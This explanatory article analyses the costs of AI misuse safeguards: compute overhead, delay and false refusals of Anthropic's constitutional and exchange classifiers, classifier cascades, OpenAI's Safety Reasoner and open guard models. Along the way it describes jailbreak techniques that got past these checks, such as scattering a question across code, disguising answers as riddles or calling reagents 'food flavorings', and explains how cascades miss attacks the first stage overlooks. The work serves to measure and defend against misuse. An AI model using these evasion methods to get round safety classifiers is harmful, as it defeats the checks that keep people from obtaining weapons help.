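# The inference overhead of misuse safeguards and how it has changed

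## What misuse safeguards are and how their cost is counted

Misuse safeguards are automated checks that AI developers run on the inputs and outputs of a language model, called the guarded model, to stop people from using it to make weapons, break into computer systems or cause similar harm. Most are classifiers, which are models that score text for harmfulness and flag it when the score passes a threshold. These classifiers are usually much smaller than the guarded model. A flag can lead to a refusal, an answer from a less capable model, or only a log entry that staff review later.

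These checks require extra computation from developers. They also make users wait longer and leave some harmless questions unanswered or answered less well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its first classifier system added 23.7% to compute and the next added roughly 1%. Other figures use half a dozen different units, and comparing percentages across units often means little.

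### Why the model's own refusals are not enough

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training, still work. An attacker might put the question in a story, encode it in a cipher, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model protected only by its training, and 4.4% succeeded once the first classifiers were in place. Those percentages apply only to the attacks Anthropic tried, and its later testing found two more families of attack that got past the same classifiers.

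Researchers have tried to build the protection into the model itself, which would add no computation when the model runs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argue against relying on this because the extra training can harm the model's general performance, further complicates the training process, and makes it harder for the developer to patch a hole quickly. A separate classifier avoids most of these problems. OpenAI has gone further with Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy at the time of each check. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI claims that staff can change the policy faster than they could retrain a classifier.

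Developers also have a commercial reason to put checks outside the model, because they can turn them off for some customers and leave them on for others. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable went to the public with the full set of classifiers, and Mythos went to a small group of vetted security organisations with some of them turned off.

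### Where a check can sit

An input classifier reads only the prompt. It can run while the guarded model is starting its answer, and it can block the answer before the user sees any of it. The prompt includes more than what the user types. On Fable 5, the checks also cover memory, web search results and files, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. This affects cost because input makes up the vast majority of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a service processes.

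An output classifier reads the guarded model's answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway, but it doesn't see the question. In Anthropic's tests, attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the resulting answer looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen that instruction.

An exchange classifier scores an answer together with the prompt that produced it. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first scores the prompt alone, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as it is generated, always with the prompt in its context. It used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

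The check can also sit inside the guarded model. A model computes large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, while it processes text, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. It takes almost no computation to run, but a developer has to train it on one particular model's activations.

Developers combine these. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a check that uses more. The share it passes on is the escalation rate. In biology, for instance, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews.

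A safeguard can also run after the answer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude write a short assessment of a conversation just after responding. The user does not see the assessment, and it does not block anything. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic found that Fable 5's assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

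### Compute, delay and false refusals

Safeguards have three kinds of cost. Compute is the processing the safeguard itself uses. Delay is any extra wait, before the answer starts or while it is streaming. A false refusal occurs when the safeguard blocks a harmless request. Many developers now soften refusals with fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model so that the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

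A developer can often reduce one drawback of a safeguard by accepting more of another. Running a check while the model generates its answer removes delay, but some harmful text may reach the user before the check finishes. A bigger classifier makes fewer mistakes but uses more compute.

Compute and delay depend on how engineers build the system, while false refusals depend heavily on the classifier's flagging threshold, which is much easier to change. For example, a service might receive a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is general.

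| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of all blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 0.80 | 85 | 15 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 77% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 lets through 4,800 more harmless requests and 35 more harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 35 could do. Help with a nerve agent could do far more harm than a rude poem, so developers accept more false refusals in the most dangerous areas. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately cautious settings and said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

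At every threshold in the table, most blocks are mistakes because harmful requests are so rare. The flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that a safeguard blocks rightly or wrongly, is therefore close to the false-refusal rate, and writers use the two interchangeably. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, while Anthropic's summary of the same work calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference matters little as long as attacks stay rare.

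Anyone can lower false refusals by raising a safeguard's threshold, so a reduction means little unless the safeguard still catches as much harm. Researchers usually hold one of these rates fixed and compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how often hired attackers got through. On live traffic, the same calibration produced lower refusal rates, 0.073% of queries for the older pair of classifiers and 0.038% for the exchange classifier.

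The right threshold also depends on what a flag does. A 1% false-positive rate is tolerable for Claude's after-the-fact assessments, which only mark conversations for review, but it would heavily burden users if every flag meant a refusal. The first stage of a cascade can also tolerate false positives, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

### Compute overhead and its denominator

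The standard measure of the first cost is compute overhead:

compute overhead = safeguard's compute ÷ guarded model's compute

In their paper on re-using representations, Cunningham and colleagues write the numerator for a cascade as the cost of the first stage plus *f* times the cost of the second, where *f* is the fraction of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. They leave out harmful traffic because they assume it is a negligible fraction of the total.

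A safeguard's percentage overhead depends partly on the cost of the model it protects, which the safeguard's designers do not control. The same classifier adds a small percentage to the cost of an expensive model and a large percentage to the cost of a cheap one. Developers rarely publish their costs, and the same authors withheld theirs for commercial reasons and used illustrative values. List prices are a rough substitute. Cunningham and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to inference costs. Anthropic's price list of October 2025 has Haiku 3.5 at $0.80 per million input tokens and Sonnet 3.5 at $3, a ratio of 27%. The close match gives some support for using list prices, though the 25% may itself come from a ratio of this kind.

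Suppose a second-stage classifier costs as much to run as Claude Haiku 4.5, listed at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and checks 5.5% of traffic, the escalation rate Anthropic recorded for one of its cascades. The table multiplies that share by the ratio of the classifier's price to each model's price. Prices for the first two models come from the October 2025 list, and prices for the others come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as it stood in November 2026. The percentages are calculated from list prices, and Anthropic has not published them.

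| Guarded model | List price per million tokens (input / output) | Overhead if the classifier checks all traffic | Overhead if it checks 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 / $75 | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 / $15 | 33% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 25% | 1.4% |

The safeguard is the same in every row, but it adds 0.4% to the cost of a model fifteen times its price and 1.8% to the cost of a model three times its price. The price of Anthropic's Opus models fell from $15 to $4 between the two lists, so a developer that kept the old classifier would have seen its overhead rise almost fourfold. Cheaper classifiers lower the overhead. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and a second stage at that price would add less than 0.1% to the cost of Fable 5.2.

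These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Prices include a profit margin, which may differ between models. The ratio of prices also probably overstates the cost, because a classifier reads the answer while the guarded model writes it, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all these models. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, using Haiku 4.5 to read both at its input price would add 2.9% to the cost of Opus 4, compared with 6.7% in the table. On the other hand, the exchanges that a first stage escalates may be longer than average, which would raise the cost.

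Overhead percentages depend on the model they are measured against. The best-known figure, Anthropic's "roughly 1%", is the overhead the newer system would add to Claude Opus 4 traffic, while the 0.05% refusal rate usually quoted with it comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Sonnet 4.5 sells for a fifth of Opus 4's price, so if price tracks compute and the two models' traffic is alike, the same system would add about 5% there, still far below 23.7%.

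### Units that do not line up

OpenAI reports safety reasoning as a share of total compute, including the safeguard's own compute, and says this share has been as high as 16% in some launches. If the total consists only of the guarded model and the safety reasoning, that equals a compute overhead of 16 ÷ 84, or 19%. However, OpenAI does not define the total, and the figure leaves out the small classifiers that run before the reasoning model. The figure is also a peak, since OpenAI describes starting a launch with stricter policies and relatively heavy compute, then adjusting the policies as it learns where the risks are. Comparing it with Anthropic's 23.7% or 1% therefore does not show which company's safeguards use less compute.

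A percentage can also be relative to an older safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues list the "relative compute overhead" of four systems as 100%, 150%, 27.8% and 3.5%, where 100% is the previous generation of classifiers. The newest system therefore uses 3.5% of the compute that generation used. Readers can easily mistake this for 3.5% of the guarded model's compute, which is a much larger amount.

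Some safeguards have a price in dollars. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is a version of OpenAI's Safety Reasoner approach that anyone can download and run. In its *OpenAI* listing, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, prices it at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Estimating the overhead from these prices requires assumptions about length, because the model reads the policy as well as the conversation and writes out its reasoning, which is billed as output. With a 1,000-token policy, the same 1,500-token exchange as before and 300 tokens of reasoning, one check costs about $0.0003, or 0.5% of the cost of the exchange on Opus 4 and 2.6% on Sonnet 4.5. A longer policy or more reasoning would raise both percentages.

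False refusals can be counted per query or per session, and the two rates can differ enormously for the same safeguard because a session may contain many queries. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of queries at random, a session of 100 queries has about a 4.9% chance of at least one block. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.05% of queries for Sonnet 4.5 and "less than 5% of sessions" for Fable 5, but these figures do not by themselves show that Fable's safeguards interrupt people a hundred times as often. They may well interrupt more, since they cover far more subjects. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how long sessions are and how blocks cluster within them.

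The newest figure is a relative change between two model versions. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure doesn't include the level of blocking for either version, and it doesn't measure compute.

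Almost all of these numbers come from the companies that built the safeguards, which also chose the models, the traffic and the test attacks. Outsiders cannot rerun a month of Claude traffic and do not know how much compute a Claude model uses. They can, however, measure how the safeguards affect answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collects some cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in testing that triggered its safeguards. The drop was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, where the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on those its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

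## Separate classifiers on the prompt and the answer

The 23.7% overhead Anthropic reported came from a pair of classifiers, one on the prompt and one on the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. They worried less about attacks that work only occasionally, because making a chemical weapon takes many steps and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them.

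### Training classifiers from written rules

The researchers first write a constitution, a plain-English list of forbidden and allowed content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the allowed topics include common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. Adding training examples generated from the list of allowed content improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to give low scores to the harmless questions used to set their thresholds.

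The researchers then give the lists to a version of Claude trained to help without refusing. It writes questions for every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out refusals. The researchers translate these examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks to produce more data, then add harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, staff edit the lists and generate the data again.

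Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned, or trained further, on this one task. The input classifier receives the whole prompt inside a template containing the question of whether the conversation is harmful. It then predicts a single token, which is its verdict.

The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading. The researchers attach a small extra layer, called a value head, which turns the classifier's internal state at each token into a probability that the finished answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the probability passes the threshold. In training, the researchers compare the prediction at every token with the label for the whole answer:

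loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, for T′ from 1 to T, of BCE(*y*, *p*(harmful given the first T′ tokens))

Here *y* is the correct label, T is the length of the answer, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which the researchers include to limit overfitting. Early in training, *p* is the score at the current token, but the researchers gradually replace it with the highest score so far. This matches live use, where the system can't restart an answer it has stopped.

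In their tests, the value head was less accurate than the next-word method, even on answers, but they chose it because it made streaming simpler. It also saves compute, since the classifier can store its work on earlier tokens, read each new token once and generate no text.

### The prototype

For the first version, Anthropic fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. It then invited people to attack the system through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Anthropic accepted 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

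Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

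The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues give no percentage for its compute overhead, and Anthropic's summary describes the prototype only as costly to run.

### The revised version

Anthropic then fine-tuned new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also expanded the list of allowed topics, used more training data and recalibrated the thresholds. The new pair covered only chemical weapons. It added 23.7% compute overhead and raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests with 10,000 machine-written prompts, the pair reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%.

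Those tests did not include human attackers. Anthropic ran a better check in February 2025, a seven-day public demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers for chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them cleared all eight questions in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, feedback a real attacker would not have. Anthropic later reported that checking the prompt and the answer separately had left gaps, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier.

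### Why the overhead is about a quarter

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from Anthropic's list prices and did not measure compute directly. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, a ratio of 32 to 1. The input classifier reads all of the input, and the output classifier reads all of the output. Ignoring the single token that the input classifier writes, the overhead is:

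overhead = *c* × (N + M) ÷ (*a* × N + *b* × M)

N and M are the numbers of input and output tokens, *c* is the classifier's price for reading a token, and *a* and *b* are the guarded model's prices for reading and writing one. The paper does not list the prices. In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*. Anthropic cut Haiku's input price to $0.80 per million tokens the following month, as it announced in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). With these prices the formula gives 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure.

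The result is close to a quarter because the classifiers read every token that the guarded model reads or writes, at 27% of that model's input price. It's a little lower than 27% because the guarded model writes the answer, at five times its input price, while the classifiers only read it.

Nearly all of this overhead comes from the input classifier, which accounts for 23.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the output classifier. The output classifier is worth its small overhead. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against the prototype, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both.

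Even with the same classifiers, the overhead also depends on the length of the prompt and the price of Haiku. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the same formula gives 11%, because most of the guarded model's cost then comes from writing the answer. Haiku cost $1 per million input tokens until December 2024. At that price the overhead would have been 30%, so Anthropic's price cut alone lowered it by about six points.

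Cunningham and colleagues gave a figure of 25% for the same pairing. This falls between 23.7%, which is based on Claude.ai traffic, and 27%, which the formula approaches as prompts get longer relative to answers.

A developer could reduce the overhead by using an even smaller classifier, but smaller classifiers tend to be less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues used a family of models in their experiments in which the four smaller members added about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much overhead as the largest. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at a fixed rate of false refusals. The larger ones also made fewer mistakes on difficult but harmless chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that small models might do better if trained on far more data than they used, which could reduce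 the overhead needed for a given level of protection.

### What the alternatives would have cost

A developer could also skip the fine-tuning and ask a strong model to judge each prompt and answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using instructions only, 32 worked examples, or a request to write out its reasoning before the verdict. All three versions blocked fewer jailbreaks than the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

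The table shows the estimated cost, based on the paper's token counts and the list prices above. The second row uses the same method for classifiers like the prototype's, whose overhead Anthropic has not published.

| Classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tokens the classifiers write per exchange | Estimated compute overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned | 1 | 24% |
| Sonnet 3.5, fine-tuned | 1 | 89% |
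| Sonnet 3.5, instructions only or 32 examples | 2 | 89% |
| Sonnet 3.5, writing out its reasoning | 483 | 100% |

The 32 examples add nothing to the estimate because the researchers assume the server has already processed and stored them. The reasoning is short but adds 11 percentage points because output tokens are expensive.

Fine-tuning saves almost no compute at a given model size, as the second and third rows show. The saving came from switching from Sonnet to Haiku, which is about a quarter of the price, and fine-tuning made the smaller model good enough. If these estimates are right, the switch cut the overhead by almost three-quarters between the prototype and the revised version.

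### Open guard models

Anthropic doesn't release its classifiers, but any developer can download an open guard model and run it alongside any model they choose. These guard models began with Meta's Llama Guard in 2023, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers according to a list of risks. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes the models that followed: WildGuard, built to withstand adversarial prompts; ShieldGemma and PolyGuard, which covered more policies and languages; and Qwen3Guard in 2025, which added a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. These models screen for broad categories of harm, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of classifiers trained on one kind of weapon.

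Most current classifiers have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. They write their verdict as text, and the length of the verdict often affects running time more than the size of the model does. Zaratiana and colleagues timed ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard on the same graphics chip. ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters and answers with a single yes or no, took 85 to 314 milliseconds per check, depending on the length of the text being checked. Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters and writes several lines of structured text, took 423 to 486 milliseconds.

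*RealGuard* (2026) also reports that guards take longer when they write more tokens. Llama Guard 3 and 4 write about three tokens per check, while Roblox Guard 1.0 writes 54 and takes several times as long. Guards that write out their reasoning before deciding take even longer. GuardReasoner took 12.6 to 15.7 times as long as RealGuard's own models, which reason without writing it out.

| Guard model | Parameters | Time per check | Measured in |
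|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 29 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 62 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | not given | 244 ms | *RealGuard* |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85–314 ms | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 423–486 ms | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26–73 ms | Zaratiana and colleagues |

These times are comparable only within one source. Zaratiana and colleagues measured GLiGuard at 73 milliseconds on a text of 1,024 tokens, while *Opir* (2026) lists it at 29. The makers of a guard also tend to run the comparisons themselves, and some of their results look odd. In the GLiGuard tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was hardly faster than the 8-billion one, and batching barely changed its throughput but raised the larger model's almost eightfold. Something in the set-up most likely slowed the smaller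 model.

GLiGuard is small because it reads the text together with a list of labels and scores all the labels in one pass, without writing any text. Its average F1 is 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on answers, compared with 69.6 and 66.5 for ShieldGemma, which is 90 times its size. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. This result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that larger classifiers do better, because Anthropic held the training data fixed and these guards learned from different data. GLiGuard's training data also comes from the same project as one of its benchmarks. On answers to harmless questions that look dangerous, mixed with truly harmful ones, it scored 74.3 and WildGuard scored 94.7.

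A single check costs very little money. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) converts running times into cloud rental prices. A fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters costs about $14 per million requests, while a support vector machine, an older type of statistical classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, costs $0.17. The cheapest methods can fail badly on unfamiliar material, though. A pipeline that combined another such classifier with a 130-million-parameter language model had an F1 of 91 on jailbreaks like those in its training data and between 48 and 57 on new kinds.

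At list prices, the pair of Haiku classifiers would cost about $16,000 per million Claude.ai exchanges, over a thousand times as much as the Gemma guard. Part of that gap comes from Anthropic's profit margin and the larger model, but the amount of text also matters. The GLiGuard and Opir timings stop at 1,024 tokens, and the average Claude.ai prompt in Anthropic's sample was 19 times as long. Even the guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which is built for live products and has a median time of 19 to 25 milliseconds, reads at most 4,096 tokens per check. About 93% of what it reads is a fixed preamble, which a server can process once and reuse, so little of each check is new text. A guard for long conversations has much more new text to read, so its overhead will be higher.

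## Checking in stages

Anthropic's exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues accepted the increase because red-teamers had found two ways around the pair, then used a cascade to reduce the compute. OpenAI also checks in stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics instead of attacks.

### Reading the whole exchange

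In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a harmful question into pieces that look harmless. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the words of a question are scattered across functions in a computer program, and the model is told to reassemble the question and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer. Their example is a riddle that calls hydrochloric acid "winter's breath", made from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". An output classifier without access to the riddle has little basis for flagging the reply.

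These attacks also make the model less capable. The researchers tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets through therefore gets worse help with chemistry, which is some protection. But the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model much less.

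An exchange classifier makes both attacks harder. A scattered question often becomes recognisable once the model starts reassembling it, and the classifier can interpret a disguised answer because it has also read the instructions for the disguise. The researchers reused their input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and had it read the answers as well. It stores the results of processing the prompt, so it doesn't have to repeat that work for each new batch of the answer.

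Cunningham and colleagues attribute the extra 50% to the larger model that now reads the answers. But in the Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, the average answer was only 3% as long as the prompt, so moving the answers to the larger model would add about 3% at most. The 50% probably reflects traffic with longer answers, or computation that a simple token count leaves out, such as looking up the stored prompt again for each batch.

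To test the exchange classifier, the researchers paid red-teamers to find a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
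|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |

The exchange classifier's rate was about half that of the older pair. Four attacks on the pair got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours by the attackers' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours.

Two vulnerabilities are too few to establish the size of the improvement. If the two systems were equally easy to break and each vulnerability were an independent event, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. The researchers don't think this difference affected the comparison much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The reasoning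 about the two attacks is as important to the case for the exchange classifier as the counts are.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a Haiku-sized classifier on all of it wastes compute. Because a cascade's first stage can tolerate many false alarms, a smaller and less accurate model is good enough for that job. The cost is:

total cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

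Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage was an internal model that costs about a third as much to run, and it escalated about 10% of traffic to the second. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report.

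The table applies the formula to other designs. Each figure is the compute the cascade uses, as a percentage of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

| First stage's cost relative to the second's | 1% escalated | 10% escalated | 30% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 34% | 43% | 63% |
| One tenth | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| One hundredth | 2% | 11% | 31% |

With a first stage that costs a third as much as the second, the cascade can save at most two-thirds of the cost of running the second stage on every exchange. If it escalates more than 67% of exchanges, it costs more than using the second stage alone. Cutting the escalation rate from 10% to 1% would save only 9 more percentage points, because the first stage accounts for most of the cost. A first stage at a tenth of the second's price would save 23 more points at the same escalation rate. This explains why Anthropic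 next replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run.

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, a larger saving than the formula alone would give, because the researchers also made other changes. The updated second-stage model and improvements to the software that runs it gave a threefold reduction without any cascade. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 given by the formula. The cascade therefore used almost 30% more compute than the formula predicts, and Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the difference.

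In their comparison, the cascade used 27.8% of the older pair's compute. If the older pair added 23.7% to the cost of the model it guarded, as Anthropic estimated for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cascade would add about 6.6% to the cost of a model at the same price. This conversion is rough because the 23.7% was estimated from list prices for an earlier version of the pair.

### What the first stage misses

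A cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker can succeed by evading either one. Even an accurate second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage misses, because it never checks that exchange.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the second stage would catch 90 of 100 harmful exchanges if it read them all, but the first stage escalates only 97. The cascade catches 87 if the second stage would have caught the three that were not escalated, and 90 if it would have missed them anyway. It cannot catch more than 90, and how close it gets depends on whether the two classifiers miss the same exchanges.

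Checking in stages also limits false refusals. The system blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, so the first stage's many false alarms use extra compute but don't add refusals. On live traffic, Anthropic's cascade refused 0.036% of queries, almost the same as the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

To limit misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming. This guards against attacks similar to those examples, but a new kind of attack could score low on the first stage, and the researchers could not easily notice because the second stage would never read the exchange. A developer could find some of these cases by sending a small random sample of unflagged traffic to the second stage. Sampling 1% would add about 2% to this cascade's compute, though harmful requests are so rare that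 most samples would contain none.

Lowering the threshold further is the more direct remedy. According to the formula, escalating 20% of traffic instead of 10% would raise the cascade's compute use by 23%, from 0.43 to 0.53 units. A developer might well think that worthwhile for the most dangerous subjects.

In red-teaming, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade over 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, practically the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Together, the two systems had seven in 795,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If all the systems were equally robust, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

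The first stage may have let some attacks through even though the rates match, because the second stage came from a newer model than the exchange classifier did and may have been better enough to offset them. Red-teaming the new second stage alone would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't do this. They also replaced four of the eight test questions, gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The last two changes probably made attacks easier to find, which would make the cascade look worse in the comparison.

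However, attackers needed 33 hours on average to find a high-risk vulnerability, less time than against the exchange classifier. No single attack in the bounty programme got detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's topic filter

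OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, whether or not it looks harmful, and Safety Reasoner then judges that content. OpenAI tunes the classifiers for high recall, so they catch nearly all the relevant content but also raise many false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues identify this topic filter as the main difference from their own cascade, whose first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. Recognising a topic should be easier than recognising an attack, and a topic filter doesn't have to anticipate new jailbreak techniques as long as the conversation still looks like biology. However, it also sends harmless questions, such as biology homework, to the second stage, which uses more compute. The escalation rate therefore depends heavily on the customers. A university biology department might trigger a review on almost every question and a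 law firm on almost none. Users may also evade a topic filter by disguising the subject, since a conversation that calls reagents "food flavorings" may not look like chemistry.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content under a policy, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The model writes out its reasoning before deciding, so each review takes far more compute than a classifier that produces a single score. In October 2025, OpenAI said these reviews used 16% of total compute at their peak, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else.

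In a cascade, the overhead from safety reasoning, excluding the small classifiers, is the escalation rate multiplied by the compute for one review as a fraction of the compute for the exchange under review. The 19% figure would require reviews that use almost twice as much compute as the exchanges if the filter escalates 10% of traffic, or about 38% as much if it escalates half. OpenAI hasn't published the escalation rate or the compute used per review, though the strict policies and heavy compute at the start of a launch would raise both.

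The launches behind the 16% may also include image and video products. OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner checks the output of its image generator and its video model, Sora 2, step by step during generation to block unsafe results in real time. The company describes its topic filter only for areas such as biology and self-harm, so Safety Reasoner may be checking all images and videos. Repeated checks would raise the overhead, but video also takes a lot of compute to generate, which would lower the overhead as a percentage. The 16% is therefore a poor guide to the overhead for a text chatbot.

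In some cases, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the answer while the review is still running, and OpenAI can step in if the review finds a problem. This saves the user time but doesn't reduce compute.

### What reasoning buys

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version of Safety Reasoner, gives test results for the company's reasoning models. In the main test, each model received several policies at once and labeled each text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if every label matched. The table also lists F1 scores on two public datasets, one that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of user queries to an open-source chatbot.

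| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safety training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
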